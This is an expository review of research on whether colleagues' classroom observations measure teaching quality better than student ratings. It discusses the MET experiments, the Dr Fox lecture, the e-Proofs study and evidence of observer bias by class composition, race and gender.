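Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) applied the stricter test to the MET scores in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*. In the 2009–10 school year, they collected each teacher's value-added score, a student survey and observers' scores for four videotaped lessons. They used these to predict how much the teacher would raise the test results of a different class. To allow for error, they set the prediction closer to average the more a measure fluctuated from year to year. For the following year, they randomly assigned class lists to teachers of the same grade and subject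 within each school.

Many pupils did not end up with the teacher they were assigned. Pupils in Dallas experienced 74 percent of the intended difference in teacher quality, but those in New York experienced only 16 percent and those in Denver none. Across the whole sample from grades 4 to 8, the figure was 29.3 percent. Kane and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the results by the share of the difference that pupils experienced. For example, if pupils assigned to the better of two teachers finish .03 of a standard deviation ahead, the estimated effect of the full difference between the teachers is .03/.293, or about .10.

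The coefficient would be 1 if actual differences matched the predicted ones on average, and 0 if the predictions had no value. For the combined measure it was .955, with a confidence interval of .71 to 1.20. But the combined measure includes value-added, which predicts later test results much better than observation does. For observation alone the coefficient was .807, and its standard error of .293 implies an interval of about .23 to 1.38. So pupils of teachers with higher observation scores did learn more, and the way schools normally allocate pupils can't explain the difference.

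A coefficient near 1 means that the predicted differences between teachers are about right on average, even if those differences are small. If observation scores imply that one teacher's pupils will finish .02 of a standard deviation ahead of another's, a coefficient of 1 means that on average they do, but .02 is a very small lead. Kane and colleagues note that observation alone predicted narrower differences between teachers than the combined measure did. Even with the combined measure, individual predictions could be badly wrong, and some teachers in the bottom tenth had larger gains than teachers with much better scores.

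The experiment can't show whether observers or students are the better guide. The student survey alone had a coefficient of .940 (standard error .311), which is statistically indistinguishable from the coefficient for observation. The experiment also doesn't support comparisons between schools, because the researchers randomised only within schools.

Bacher-Hicks and colleagues describe a study in Ecuador by Araujo, Carneiro, Cruz-Aguayo and Schady (2016), in which kindergartens assigned children to teachers almost at random and children learned more with teachers who had higher observation scores. In Bacher-Hicks and colleagues' own experiment, with 66 American mathematics teachers, teachers' earlier observation scores predicted their scores after random assignment. This is evidence that the scores reflect something about the teacher and not just the class, but it doesn't show whether pupils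 learned more with higher-scoring teachers.

### Evidence from a business school

In the most direct university study, colleagues' scores predicted student learning better than student ratings did. Galbraith and Merrill (2012), in *Predicting student achievement in university-level business and economics classes*, used the annual classroom observations that one university's School of Business and Economics carried out on its own staff. In both of their samples, one of parallel sections of a single course and one of different courses across the school, teachers with higher scores from colleagues had students who did better on the school's measures of learning outcomes.

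A university would want this comparison, but the study is narrow. The multisection sample comes from one course, because the next largest course had only three instructors. Uttl and colleagues found that small multisection studies exaggerated the correlation between student ratings and learning, and there is no reason to expect peer observation to be different. In the sample of different courses, some teachers' outcomes could be higher because their subject was easier or their assessment more lenient.

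Galbraith and Merrill also had only one peer score for each teacher and did not know which class the observer had visited. The colleague might have watched a finance seminar while the outcomes came from an introductory course. Such a mismatch would normally weaken the correlation, so finding one is slightly encouraging. But colleagues in the same school may have already known whose students tended to do well and scored the teachers accordingly.

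A positive result at one school is not enough to show that peer observation generally beats student ratings. The study does show that routine visits by colleagues can provide some information about learning, even outside a large research project.

### Quick impressions and structured scores

The judges' failure in the video experiments conflicts less with the large studies than it seems to. By the formula above, an observer whose scores correlate at .20 with value-added would put an average of 56 percent of teachers in the correct half. The rate would be somewhat higher for teachers picked from opposite ends of the range, as in Tennessee. But a judge who has to name four good teachers out of eight can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, so an experiment on so few teachers could easily miss a skill that shows up clearly among a thousand.

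There are also reasons to expect more from structured scores. The MET observers saw four lessons per teacher, so one unusual lesson counted for less, and they used forms that listed what to look for. Strong and colleagues found that some CLASS items about instructional behaviour predicted which teachers were effective, although the observers' overall judgements did not. They suspect that people judging a busy classroom rely on fast, automatic thinking when they need slower, more deliberate thinking.

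The psychologist Nalini Ambady and a colleague showed students very short clips of teachers with the sound missing or distorted. The students' ratings closely matched those of people who had seen the same teachers for a whole term, Education Week (1995) reported. Ratings based on two-second clips matched almost as well as those based on longer ones. Nobody can judge an explanation in two seconds without hearing it, so the viewers must have been responding to the teacher's manner. The term-long ratings may also have reflected manner. A quick impression can therefore accurately predict what other people will think of a teacher but still be a poor guide to what the students will learn.

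Gargani and Strong tried to build a form that would do better. They wanted it to predict learning, whereas the authors of most existing forms had started from standards of good teaching. They called it the Rapid Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness (RATE). Its final version has six items, each on a three-point scale:

- the lesson's objective
- the means of instruction
- the teacher's questioning
- the clarity with which the teacher presents concepts
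- the time pupils spend on the task
- how well the pupils understand

Raters trained for about four hours. They scored a lesson separately, then compared notes with a partner and could revise their scores.

In the first trial, two undergraduates with no teaching experience watched whole lessons by six of the Californian teachers and correctly sorted them into four high performers and two low performers. There are 15 ways to choose two teachers from six, so guessing would get all six right about 7 percent of the time. With the eight Tennessee teachers, five pairs of raters each classified 75 percent correctly. One pair watched whole lessons, and the other four watched only the first 20 minutes.

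Gargani and Strong put the probability that all five pairs would do so well by chance at .001, treating the pairs as five independent tests. A pair that guessed would get at least 75 percent right about 24 percent of the time (17 of the 70 ways to choose four teachers from eight), and .24 to the fifth power is about .001. But all five pairs judged the same eight lessons, and the earlier experiments had shown that judges tend to agree even when they are wrong. If they all respond to the same features of a lesson, five pairs provide little more evidence than one. Gargani and Strong also shortened the form partway through these trials by dropping items that were not associated with value-added. Four of the five pairs then used the shortened form on the same teachers.

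A trial with 27 volunteer teachers, nearly all of them new to the research, is more convincing because the researchers did not pick teachers from the extremes. One group of three raters placed 78 percent of the teachers correctly above or below the district average, and its scores correlated .40 with that year's value-added. A group of six placed 70 percent correctly, with a correlation of .20. Correlations of that size would normally produce about 63 and 56 percent correct placements, so some of the success was probably luck. Still, even .20 is near the top of the range for the MET forms in mathematics, and the raters had seen only 20 minutes of one lesson.

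If RATE works, observers don't always need to see several lessons, and most of its advantage must come from directing their attention. The trials can't establish the source of that advantage. On the same eight Tennessee teachers, CLASS observers did no better than chance and RATE raters got 75 percent right, but the CLASS observers saw shorter clips and the RATE raters could discuss their scores. The claim needs a direct comparison in which raters use different forms on the same videos. Gargani and Strong, who both designed and tested RATE, planned such a comparison using the MET videos.

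A form may matter less when the judge knows the teacher well. *Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Teacher Effectiveness* (Rockoff and Speroni, 2011) found that subjective evaluations of New York City teachers early in their careers predicted the achievement gains of their future pupils. These evaluations predicted gains about as well as objective measures did, and they added to what those measures could predict. An experienced person's overall judgement can therefore be informative, though its value probably depends a good deal on how much that person has seen.

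### What the tests leave out

All these studies compare observation scores with test results, which don't exist for most teachers. Steinberg and Sartain (2015) report that more than 70 percent of American schoolteachers work in grades or subjects without standardised achievement tests. The share must be even higher in universities, since a seminar on medieval history, for example, usually has one teacher, one group of students and an exam that the teacher wrote. Nobody can check directly whether observation scores track learning in such a course. A committee has to assume that what holds for primary-school mathematics also holds for medieval history, and the weaker MET correlations for English are a reason to doubt that.

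The answer also depends on the test. Kane and colleagues gave some pupils a second set of tests, with written answers in reading and questions about concepts in mathematics. Teachers they had predicted would raise state test results by one unit raised results on the second tests by only about 0.7. Some of what looks like good teaching on a state test evidently does not carry over to other tests of the same subject.

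These tests do not measure other results of teaching, such as whether students come to like a subject, choose to study more of it or learn to work on their own. An observer who gives credit for these things may be right even if their scores correlate only weakly with exam results. By Marsh's reasoning about student ratings, a score for one aspect of teaching, for example organisation, should match some outcomes better than others.

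When an observer's score and test results conflict for a teacher, the correlation alone cannot show which is wrong. Most researchers assume the observer is wrong, but Hill, Kapitula and Umland (2011), in a study of mathematics teachers that Gargani and Strong describe, used observation scores as the standard and tested whether value-added rankings reflected good teaching. The correlations ranged from .30 to .56 depending on the statistical model, and Hill and her colleagues concluded that value-added scores on their own were not enough to identify teachers for reward or dismissal.

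Whether an observer's scores match student learning can also depend on when students are tested. In Carrell and West's study, senior professors' students did better only in later courses, so an observer who preferred those professors would have seemed wrong based on the calculus results but right a year or two later.

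## Do experts see substance that students miss?

The main reason to ask colleagues to review teaching is that they may notice what students miss. A student new to thermodynamics can tell whether an explanation made sense, but will find it much harder to tell whether it was correct or whether the lecturer skipped a topic that next year's course depends on.

### What each judge can see

The usual proposal is that colleagues judge content and students judge delivery. Sorcinelli, in *An Approach to Colleague Evaluation of Classroom Instruction*, argues that a colleague from the same or a related department can best judge a teacher's command of the subject, the choice and depth of the material, and whether it is up to date. A colleague who reads the assignments and exam papers can also judge whether the course is as demanding as others at its level. Students know whether a beginner could follow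 the lectures, whether the teacher answered questions outside class, and whether later classes were as well prepared as early ones.

Academics seem to find this division natural. Ackerman, Gross and Vigneron (2009), in *Peer Observation Reports and Student Evaluations of Teaching*, interviewed eight American university teachers, most of them in marketing or management. Seven said that colleagues were the experts on teaching quality overall, and seven would trust colleagues on content and students on delivery. One pointed out that students are learning the material for the first time and take the professor's word that it is important and current. But the interviews did not test how accurately colleagues or students judge teaching, and professors have some interest in believing that professors judge best.

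Mathematics offers better evidence, because a proof can be plainly wrong. One common mistake is to prove the converse of a claim. For example, someone trying to show that every multiple of four is even might mistakenly start from even numbers and try to reach multiples of four. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) reviews research in which mathematicians tended to spot false statements and reject arguments for the converse, while undergraduates did not do so reliably. Eye-tracking suggests this is because undergraduates searched much less for the logical links in an argument. So if a lecturer proved the converse, students might well miss the mistake, but a colleague would probably notice it. The mathematicians did disagree about how large a gap a proof may leave for the reader to fill, and a colleague judging a lecture has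 to make many decisions of that less clear-cut kind.

Universities sometimes ask students questions that students can't answer. Ackerman and colleagues report that student forms at their own university include an item on whether the instructor communicates recent advances in the field. A first-year student has to rely on the instructor to know what is recent.

Sorcinelli adapted a form for colleagues from a student questionnaire, and only five of the form's 17 rating items concern knowledge of the content. Most of the others cover matters students can also give an opinion on, such as whether the teacher is enthusiastic or makes them feel free to ask questions. A colleague who fills it in will mostly repeat the students' work with a much smaller sample.

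### How far students and experts agree

Feldman's 1989 review collected correlations between student ratings and other people's ratings of the same university teachers. Benton and Cashin report the averages in *Student Ratings of Teaching*.

| Who else rated the teacher | Average correlation with student ratings |
|---|---|
| Former students | .69 |
| Colleagues | .55 |
| Trained observers | .50 |
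| Administrators | .39 |
| The teachers themselves | .29 |

Benton and Cashin count these figures as evidence that student ratings are valid. The argument works only if the other raters judged teaching independently of students, and colleagues often may not have. Benton and Cashin report the .55 in a discussion of ratings that colleagues gave without observing classes, and Marsh thinks colleagues in such studies probably relied on information from students. A professor who has read five years of a lecturer's student ratings for a promotion committee will tend to agree with them. Colleagues seem to agree with students less when they have watched the teaching. At the new university that Centra studied, where colleagues visited classes, their scores correlated only .20 with student ratings.

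The trained observers' correlation of .50 is better evidence of independent agreement, but it comes from just five studies. Former students are hardly a separate group of judges. In one study that Benton and Cashin cite, the same people rated their teachers again at least a year after graduation, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of .83. That counts against the belief, held by several of Ackerman's interviewees, that students often learn to appreciate a demanding teacher only later. It doesn't show that the first ratings were right, because students who were misled by a lecturer's charm may still be misled years later.

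Agreement also varies with the question. In the 329 courses where Marsh also had instructors rate themselves, their ratings correlated with the students' at .69 on workload and .64 on enthusiasm, but at .17 on exams and grading, after correction for unreliability. Students and teachers can both see how much work there is and how lively the teacher seems. Whether an exam was fair depends on a standard that students may not know, but teachers have a stake in thinking their own exams fair. Because the figures are corrected for unreliability, the .17 probably reflects a real difference of view, but we can't tell from it whose view is better.

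Students and teachers also value slightly different things. Benton and Cashin describe Feldman's separate review of 31 studies, in which the two groups' ideas of effective teaching correlated at .71 on average. Students cared more about whether a teacher was interesting, spoke well and was available to help. Teachers put more weight on challenge, high standards and getting students to learn on their own initiative. A colleague and a class may therefore notice the same things about a lecturer and still give different overall scores.

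### How much disagreement is noise?

When an expert's score differs from the students' scores, the expert may have noticed something the students missed or may have seen too little of the teaching. Van der Lans (2018), in *On the "association between two things"*, estimated how much seeing too little matters. Colleagues, most of whom taught the same class, visited each of 56 teachers in Dutch secondary schools up to three times, and the pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, filled in a survey. With the same two measures, the predicted correlation between observations and surveys ranged from .10 to .80, depending on the number of visits and pupils and on how the researcher matched teachers to classes.

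The prediction uses the same logic as the reliability formula:

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + observation error/visits + survey error/pupils)

Van der Lans put the variance between teachers at .47. Adding up the main error terms gives about 1.97 for one visit and 2.08 for one pupil. The few remaining terms are small enough to leave out. With 25 pupils and one visit, the predicted correlation is

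.47 / (.47 + 1.97 + 2.08/25) = .19

and with three visits, each by a different colleague, it is

.47 / (.47 + 1.97/3 + 2.08/25) = .39

The correlation doubles in the second calculation because two more people observe. The teachers, pupils and colleagues are otherwise no different. On these figures, noise alone could explain why a university finds a correlation of only about .2 between one colleague's judgment from a single visit and the class's ratings. A correlation that low therefore doesn't show that colleagues see a side of teaching that students miss.

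Agreement can also be too high, because some classes are easier to teach and a teacher with an easy class gets better scores from both observers and pupils. Van der Lans could separate the class from the teacher because several teachers taught each class. Usually each teacher is judged with only one class, so the class's contribution (.38 in the observations and .26 in the surveys) counts as part of the teacher's. The shared variance in the formula then rises from .47 to 1.11, and the predicted correlations rise to .35 for one visit and .60 for three. The extra agreement is shared error, since observers and pupils both attribute the class's effect to the teacher.

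The model assumes that observers and pupils are measuring the same underlying quality. With enough visits and pupils, it always predicts a correlation close to 1 between their ratings. It can therefore show how much of the disagreement could be due to noise, but it can't rule out that experts and students really see different things.

There is some sign that experts see substance that students miss. Van der Lans cites an analysis of the MET data by Martínez and colleagues in which observers' scores correlated only .15 to .30 with student surveys, even though two observers covered four lessons per teacher. The comparison is uncertain because the analysis adjusted the scores for pupils' earlier results.

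The main support for the high end of van der Lans's range is Murray's 1983 study of university teachers, in which six to eight observers watched each teacher. Van der Lans takes the study's figure of .76 to be the correlation between observers and students, but Benton and Cashin report it as the reliability of the observers' ratings, meaning how well the observers agreed with one another. If they are right, the prediction of very high agreement with students loses its best real example.

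### What a second judge can add

An invented example shows why the amount of agreement is a poor guide to the value of a second opinion. Suppose a class's score for its teacher is the sum of two parts:

students' score = learning + charm

Learning is how much the teacher's students learn. Charm is whatever in the teacher's manner raises the students' score without raising learning. The score is the sum of the two. They are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 2 and its correlation with learning is 1/√2, or .71.

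If an expert responds to charm just as strongly, the expert's score is also learning plus charm. It agrees perfectly with the students' score, so averaging the two leaves the correlation with learning at .71, and the university gains nothing from the expert's time.

Suppose instead that the expert is not swayed by charm but has seen only a lesson or two, so the expert's score equals learning plus noise with a variance of 1.5. Alone, this score is worse than the students' score, and its correlation with learning is 1/√2.5, or .63. But averaging the two scores halves each error, which cuts its variance to a quarter. The average has an error variance of 1/4 + 1.5/4 = .625, and its correlation with learning is 1/√1.625, or .78.

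The table also includes two less ideal experts. One is half as susceptible to charm as the students and as noisy as the immune expert. The other is fully susceptible to charm and extremely noisy.

| Expert | Correlation with students' score | Expert alone, correlation with learning | Average of both, correlation with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully charmed, no noise | 1.00 | .71 | .71 |
| Immune, noise variance 1.5 | .45 | .63 | .78 |
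| Half charmed, noise variance 1.5 | .64 | .60 | .72 |
| Fully charmed, noise variance 8 | .45 | .32 | .50 |

The immune expert and the very noisy expert agree with the students equally well, at .45. Averaging the students' ratings with the immune expert's improves the score, but averaging them with the noisy expert's makes it much worse, so a committee that knew only the .45 could not tell which expert it had. The half-charmed expert, perhaps the most realistic of the four, barely improves the score.

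Extra visits reduce only some of these errors. Averaging the ratings of four experts who are immune to charm, then combining that average with the student ratings, would bring the correlation to .86, but with fully charmed experts it could not exceed .71, however many took part. The judges in Strong and colleagues' video experiments agreed closely but could not pick out the effective teachers, so adding more judges would not have fixed the problem.

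In practice, charm is less separate from learning than the example assumes. One of Ackerman's interviewees said that students who are irritated with a teacher work less and so learn less. If a teacher's engaging manner gets students to do the reading, a judge who ignores that manner will miss part of what makes the teacher effective.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported that professional audiences had praised a talk with almost no content. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. They coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and plenty of jokes. The audiences, some of whom watched a recording, totalled 55 people, including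 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educational administrators. Most of their questionnaire answers were favourable, and one person reported having read Dr Fox's publications.

In the original Dr Fox study, trained professionals gave the favourable ratings, but people often retell it as a story about students. One professor interviewed by Ackerman and colleagues argued that students can't judge content, and recalled a study in which a class preferred an enthusiastic speaker with nothing to say to a dry one with good material. The professor may have been misremembering the Dr Fox study, or recalling later experiments that did use students.

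Dr Fox's audience were not experts in game theory, however. A psychiatrist listening to a lecture on game theory is in much the same position as a first-year student, so the study doesn't show what a game theorist would have noticed. It is relevant to the common university practice of using observers from other departments, who may know as little about the subject as that audience did.

The researchers also did not compare the talk with a sound lecture on the same subject, which might have scored much higher, or test whether anyone had learned anything. Several questions concerned delivery, so listeners who answered that Dr Fox seemed interested in his subject were describing the performance fairly. When Peer and Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students in 2014, the students again rated it favourably but did not believe they had learned much from it, so they were less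 thoroughly fooled about its substance than the legend suggests.

Other researchers separated the effects of delivery and content by recording versions of a lecture that varied in liveliness and amount of information. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982. Livelier delivery raised students' ratings considerably but their test scores only slightly, while extra content raised test scores more than ratings. These results support the idea that charm can raise student ratings without much learning. They don't show whether experts in the subject would be less swayed by it.

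### The e-Proofs

A case at Loughborough University in England is more troubling for expert review, because the people involved did know the subject. Lara Alcock, who taught analysis to about 115 second- and third-year students, thought students had to follow proofs too fast in lectures and were left with no record of the spoken explanation. Alcock built eight "e-Proofs", each presenting one proof over a series of screens. Boxes, arrows and greyed-out text directed attention to the relevant lines, and a short, replayable audio commentary explained each step. The design followed published advice on multimedia learning.

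Students liked the e-Proofs, and the 38 who answered a survey rated them 25.5 out of 32 on average. Colleagues observed the e-Proofs in use, and Inglis counts their observations among the evidence in favour. Alcock then applied for funding from JISC, a British body that supports digital technology in universities. After an expert review and an interview, JISC awarded £80,000 to develop more e-Proofs. *Investigating and improving undergraduate proof comprehension* (Alcock, Hodds and colleagues, 2015) later gave the full account in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

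Roy and colleagues later randomly assigned 49 students to study an unfamiliar proof for 15 minutes, 21 with an e-Proof and 28 with a printed version without extra explanation. All took a comprehension test immediately and the same test two weeks later. The e-Proof group's score fell by 2.8 points out of 18 between the tests, while the print group's fell by 1.3.

Averaged over both tests, the two groups scored almost the same. The e-Proof students must therefore have been slightly ahead at first and slightly behind two weeks later, by about three-quarters of a point each time. Inglis's claim that "E-Proofs don't work" goes a little further than this result supports. The experiment covered one proof, which was new to the students, and one group worked at computers while the other worked on paper. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that e-Proofs might be more useful for revision, or that another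 lecturer might design better ones.

Still, the students did not get the benefit that everybody had expected. A third group in the experiment saw the proof in an ordinary lecture, which the e-Proof was meant to improve on. According to *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), the e-Proof students did significantly worse than this group on both tests.

A second experiment suggests why people liked e-Proofs so much. Roy and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read proofs in both formats. Readers' eyes rest longer on each point when the material takes more mental work. The average pause was about 301 milliseconds for textbook proofs and 300 for e-Proofs while the commentary was playing, but only 287 for e-Proofs while it was silent. With an explanation available, students apparently put less effort into working out the proof themselves. Roy and colleagues think this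 made the proof easier to follow at the time but left it less firmly connected to what the students already knew. On that account, the students honestly reported how easy the proof had been to understand, but they had no way of knowing how much they would forget.

Colleagues also missed the problem with the e-Proofs. A mathematician can catch mistakes in a proof that students would miss, but the mathematics in the e-Proofs was correct and clearly explained. An expert who watched a class use them would have seen good content and satisfied students. Knowing the subject did not help because the fault was in what the students did with the explanation, and it became visible only two weeks later.

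The funding reviewers had a further reason to repeat the mistake, because Alcock had based the application on feedback from students and colleagues. They therefore started from the favourable opinions they were supposed to check. A university can prevent this fairly easily by withholding student ratings from reviewers until they have submitted their reports. This would not have helped the colleagues who saw the e-Proofs in class, because they were responding to the same clear explanations as the students. A 20-minute test two weeks later revealed the problem that the students, colleagues and reviewers had all missed.

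## What biases do colleagues and supervisors bring?

Unlike a stranger, a colleague who observes a lecture may know that the lecturer has just won a large grant, shirks committee work or will sit on the observer's promotion panel next year. This knowledge can bias scores in the same direction on every visit. Most of the evidence comes from American schools, where observation scores affect teachers' careers and districts keep the records that researchers need.

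### Leniency towards people one works with

Observers have to keep working with a colleague they give a low score, so high scores are easier for everybody. *The Widget Effect*, a 2009 report cited in the American education magazine Kappan, found that over 99 percent of teachers had satisfactory ratings. The university colleagues in Centra's study also gave generous ratings. But high scores don't prove leniency, since most teachers may well be satisfactory. A better test is to send two kinds of observer to the same lessons.

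*Classroom Observations*, a blog post by the American Institutes for Research (AIR), describes an AIR study in a large suburban school district. In the study, 28 principals and 10 peer observers, who were also teachers, scored the same lessons at the same time. The principals visited only their own schools, while the peers worked across schools and did not know the teachers. On average, the principals were more lenient.

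All eight of the most lenient observers were principals, but principals made up 28 of the 38 observers, so this would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. Five of the eight strictest observers were also principals, close to the six expected by chance. The study also can't separate the effect of acquaintance from that of training, because only the peers had trained for the task. AIR suggests that principals may have wanted to keep their teachers happy, or may have scored what they knew about a teacher from outside the lesson.

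The wide range among the principals is a bigger problem than their average leniency, because each principal scores only one school's teachers.

### Knowing the teacher already

*Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (Whitehurst, Chingos and Lindquist, 2014) covers four urban school districts. In districts where teachers were observed by both administrators from their own schools and staff from the district's central office, it compares the two groups' scores. The table shows how stable each group's scores were from year to year and how well they predicted teachers' value-added scores the following year.

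| Observer | Correlation between years | Correlation with next year's value-added | Same, corrected for unsteadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator from the school | .61 | .15 | .19 |
| Staff from outside the school | .49 | .21 | .30 |

The last column divides each correlation with value-added by the square root of the correlation between years, the usual correction for an unsteady measure. Normally a steadier measure predicts better. The administrators' scores were steadier but predicted value-added less well, so part of what stayed the same from year to year probably had little to do with pupils' test gains. Whitehurst and colleagues think that part was the principal's settled opinion of the teacher.

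The same pattern could arise without any favouritism if some principals are more lenient than others. A lenient principal raises the same teachers' scores every year, but this doesn't make their pupils learn more. Central staff who visit many schools apply one standard to all of them. Administrators may also know about good work that tests don't measure.

The difference is modest, and Whitehurst and colleagues give no margin of error for it. At a correlation of .21, the higher-scoring of two teachers would also have the higher value-added about 57 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent at a correlation of .15. In Hillsborough County, administrators and outside observers ranked teachers in much the same order, so prior opinion can't have dominated the scores there.

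Academics often know each other's research better than their teaching. Murray compared peer and student ratings in 1980 and judged peer ratings to be less reliable and valid than student ratings, worse for morale and "more affected by non-instructional factors such as research productivity". Marsh quotes this conclusion without figures that would show the size of the effect. A link between publications and peer scores might not be entirely bias, since active researchers may teach more current material. A study could isolate the bias by having academics score the same recorded lecture with different publication lists attached.

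Two studies from the 1950s that Marsh describes fit the idea that colleagues and supervisors rely on a shared reputation. Morsh and colleagues found that peers and supervisors agreed with each other, even though their ratings did not track achievement. Webb and Nolan found that instructors' self-ratings matched their students' ratings well, but that neither correlated positively with supervisors' ratings. In 1984, Marsh concluded from very few studies that universities should not use peer evaluations in personnel decisions, but Galbraith and Merrill's later results from a business school point the other way.

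A colleague who has already seen the lecturer's student ratings may also simply repeat them.

### Taste and staged lessons

An academic who has lectured for twenty years may see a class working in groups and conclude that the teacher is avoiding work. Researchers have hardly measured this preference for one's own style in individual observers, but a scoring form can also favor one style. Whitehurst and colleagues note that the Framework for Teaching gives its top mark for questioning and discussion only if students come up with many of the questions themselves. A superb lecture to 300 people could not earn that mark. A shared form may therefore make observers more consistent by replacing their different preferences with those of the person who wrote it.

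Teachers can prepare something special for the visitor. Marsh cites a 1981 study by Ward, Clark and Harrison in which a colleague's presence apparently changed how the instructor taught. Such preparation may have little effect on how teachers rank against each other. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues point out that Ho and Kane found teachers' rankings were stable between lessons the teachers had chosen and other lessons.

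Staging matters more when a committee applies a fixed standard than when it ranks lecturers. Suppose two lecturers' ordinary classes deserve 2.5 and 3.5, and each gains half a point by preparing for the visit. The committee will still rank them correctly, but if the pass mark is 3, it will wrongly pass the first. Ho and Kane's teachers had also volunteered for research, whereas a lecturer seeking tenure has more reason to save the best class for the visitor. Chicago's public schools use both announced and unannounced visits. According to Godbout-Kinney and Watson, the teacher under review in a university usually takes the lead in choosing what reviewers look at.

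### The students in the room

A teacher's observation score also depends on their pupils. In the four districts that Whitehurst and colleagues studied, 9 percent of teachers whose pupils arrived with the lowest test results scored in the top fifth on observation, compared with 37 percent of teachers whose pupils arrived with the highest. The same teachers also scored higher when they had stronger pupils, so although better teachers may get better classes, that can't be the main reason for the gap.

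The MET project's random assignment of classes allows a stricter test, and Steinberg and Garrett used the project's data in a 2016 study. eSchool News (2016) reported that teachers with higher-achieving pupils scored better on communicating with students and engaging them in learning, while scores for questioning techniques and for using assessment in teaching were largely unrelated to pupils' achievement. A responsive class makes a teacher's communication look better, but a teacher can plan good questions for any class.

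Gill, Shoji and colleagues (2016) also used the randomised MET classes, 457 in English and 396 in mathematics, for *The content, predictive power, and potential bias in five widely used teacher observation instruments*. They tested whether observation scores depended on the assigned class's share of pupils from racial or ethnic minorities, its share eligible for subsidised school lunches, and its average earlier results in English and in mathematics. Of 156 tests, 18 were statistically significant, compared with about eight expected by chance alone.

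Fifteen of the 18 significant results were in English. On the Framework for Teaching, a class with 25 percentage points more minority pupils lowered the teacher's overall score by about 0.18 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average teacher from the 50th percentile to the 43rd. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because some pupils did not stay in their assigned classes. The only three significant results in mathematics all favoured teachers with weaker or poorer classes, which looks like chance.

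Education Week's (2016) account of Steinberg and Garrett's study gives a possible reason for the difference between subjects, which is that mathematics teaching tends to be more direct and to rely less on group work and conversation. But the evidence on mathematics is not consistent. Penn GSE's *Study calls into Question the Effectiveness and Fairness of Many High-Stakes Teacher Evaluations* reports from the same research that mathematics teachers were six times as likely to be top performers when they had the highest-achieving pupils, while English teachers were twice as likely.

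Random assignment shows that the class affected the score, but not that the observer was unfair. Gill and colleagues give two explanations. Observers or their forms may penalise teachers who sensibly adapt to a weaker class, or teachers may expect less of such classes and really teach them worse. Raters also used a third form, designed for English lessons, on the same 457 classes, and none of its 24 tests was significant. This gives some support to the first explanation, since worse teaching might be expected to lower scores on this form too, although the form may simply measure different things.

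Delgado and Sartain (2026), in *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the scores of 10,934 Chicago public school teachers, each across different years at the same school. Their measure of the class combined pupils' earlier test results, grades, attendance, suspensions and repeated years. When this measure rose by one standard deviation, the teacher's score from the principal or assistant principal rose by 0.07 of a standard deviation.

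Teachers' value-added scores and their results on a separate measure of pupils' progress fell with better classes, when both should have risen if those classes made teachers more effective. Delgado and Sartain conclude that evaluator bias is the main cause of the higher observation scores. That is plausible, but high-achieving pupils may have less room to improve on a test, which could hide a real gain in teaching. They also found that better classes raised scores for planning and professional responsibilities by .05, although much of that work takes place outside the lesson. This suggests that a general good impression influenced the evaluators.

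Campbell and Ronfeldt (2016) raised similar concerns about fairness in *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*. In a later article on the randomised MET classes, they also found higher scores for teachers with higher-achieving pupils. According to Delgado and Sartain, Campbell and Ronfeldt suspected that both observer bias and real differences in teaching contributed, but could not separate the two.

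### Race and gender gaps

To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that people who teach equally well get different scores because of who they are or whom they teach. A difference between two groups' average scores is not enough to show this.

In the first eight years of Tennessee's teacher evaluation system, white teachers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than Black teachers on classroom observations, and women scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than men (Grissom and Bartanen, 2021, *Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations*). *Exploring Race and Gender Gaps in Classroom Observation Scores in Tennessee* (Grissom, Bartanen and Toone, 2021) found that the gaps remained between teachers with similar qualifications whose students had similar test scores and other outcomes.

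The race gap was largest in schools where Black teachers had few or no Black colleagues, and it depended partly on which students the teachers had. Teachers also scored slightly higher with an observer of their own race. These patterns are fairly good evidence that something other than teaching quality contributes to the gap. The gender gap is twice as large but harder to interpret. Sharing the observer's gender made no difference to scores, and Grissom and colleagues say they have few clues to the gap's cause. Women may do more of the things that earn points on the observation form but that tests don't measure, or male and female observers may share the same stereotype.

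Chicago's race gap seems to have a different explanation. The UNC School of Education reports that the typical Black teacher in Chicago ranked at the 37th percentile on observation scores and the typical white teacher at the 55th. Steinberg and Sartain (2020), in *What explains the race gap in teacher performance ratings?*, found that teachers' value-added explained none of this gap, and that it didn't matter whether the evaluator and teacher were the same race. Differences between schools explained most of the gap, and the poverty, earlier achievement and past misconduct of teachers' pupils explained the rest.

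The Chicago result doesn't mean the scores were fair. Black teachers tended to work in schools with fewer resources and less consistent leadership, according to Chalkbeat's *New study says Chicago's teacher evaluation may penalize Black educators* (2020). Some of their lessons may have suffered as a result, but a district that dismisses teachers based on unadjusted scores still penalises them for conditions they did not create.

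*Teacher Evaluation Systems* (2022), a conference paper, tested individual items on an observation form for bias. It found that teachers of comparable expertise but different identities received systematically different ratings on some items. Such analyses usually match teachers by their overall scores on the form, so they can detect an item that behaves differently from the rest but not a bias that affects every item equally.

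### Would a different judge be fairer?

Godbout-Kinney and Watson argue that a well-designed peer review would not introduce bias in the same way as student ratings, which they say disadvantage women and minority academics. They don't test their claim about peer review. Testing it would be difficult at many universities because peer reviews consist mostly of written comments, and a committee can't calculate an average gap between groups from those. With student ratings, a university can at least check whether one group scores lower.

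Evidence from schools gives little reason to assume that professional observers are unbiased. Their gender gap may even be the reverse of the one reported in student ratings, since Tennessee's observers scored women higher than men. Schools and universities differ too much for a direct comparison, and reviews disagree about whether student ratings have a gender gap. But a university that replaced student ratings with colleagues' reviews could exchange one gender gap for another without noticing.

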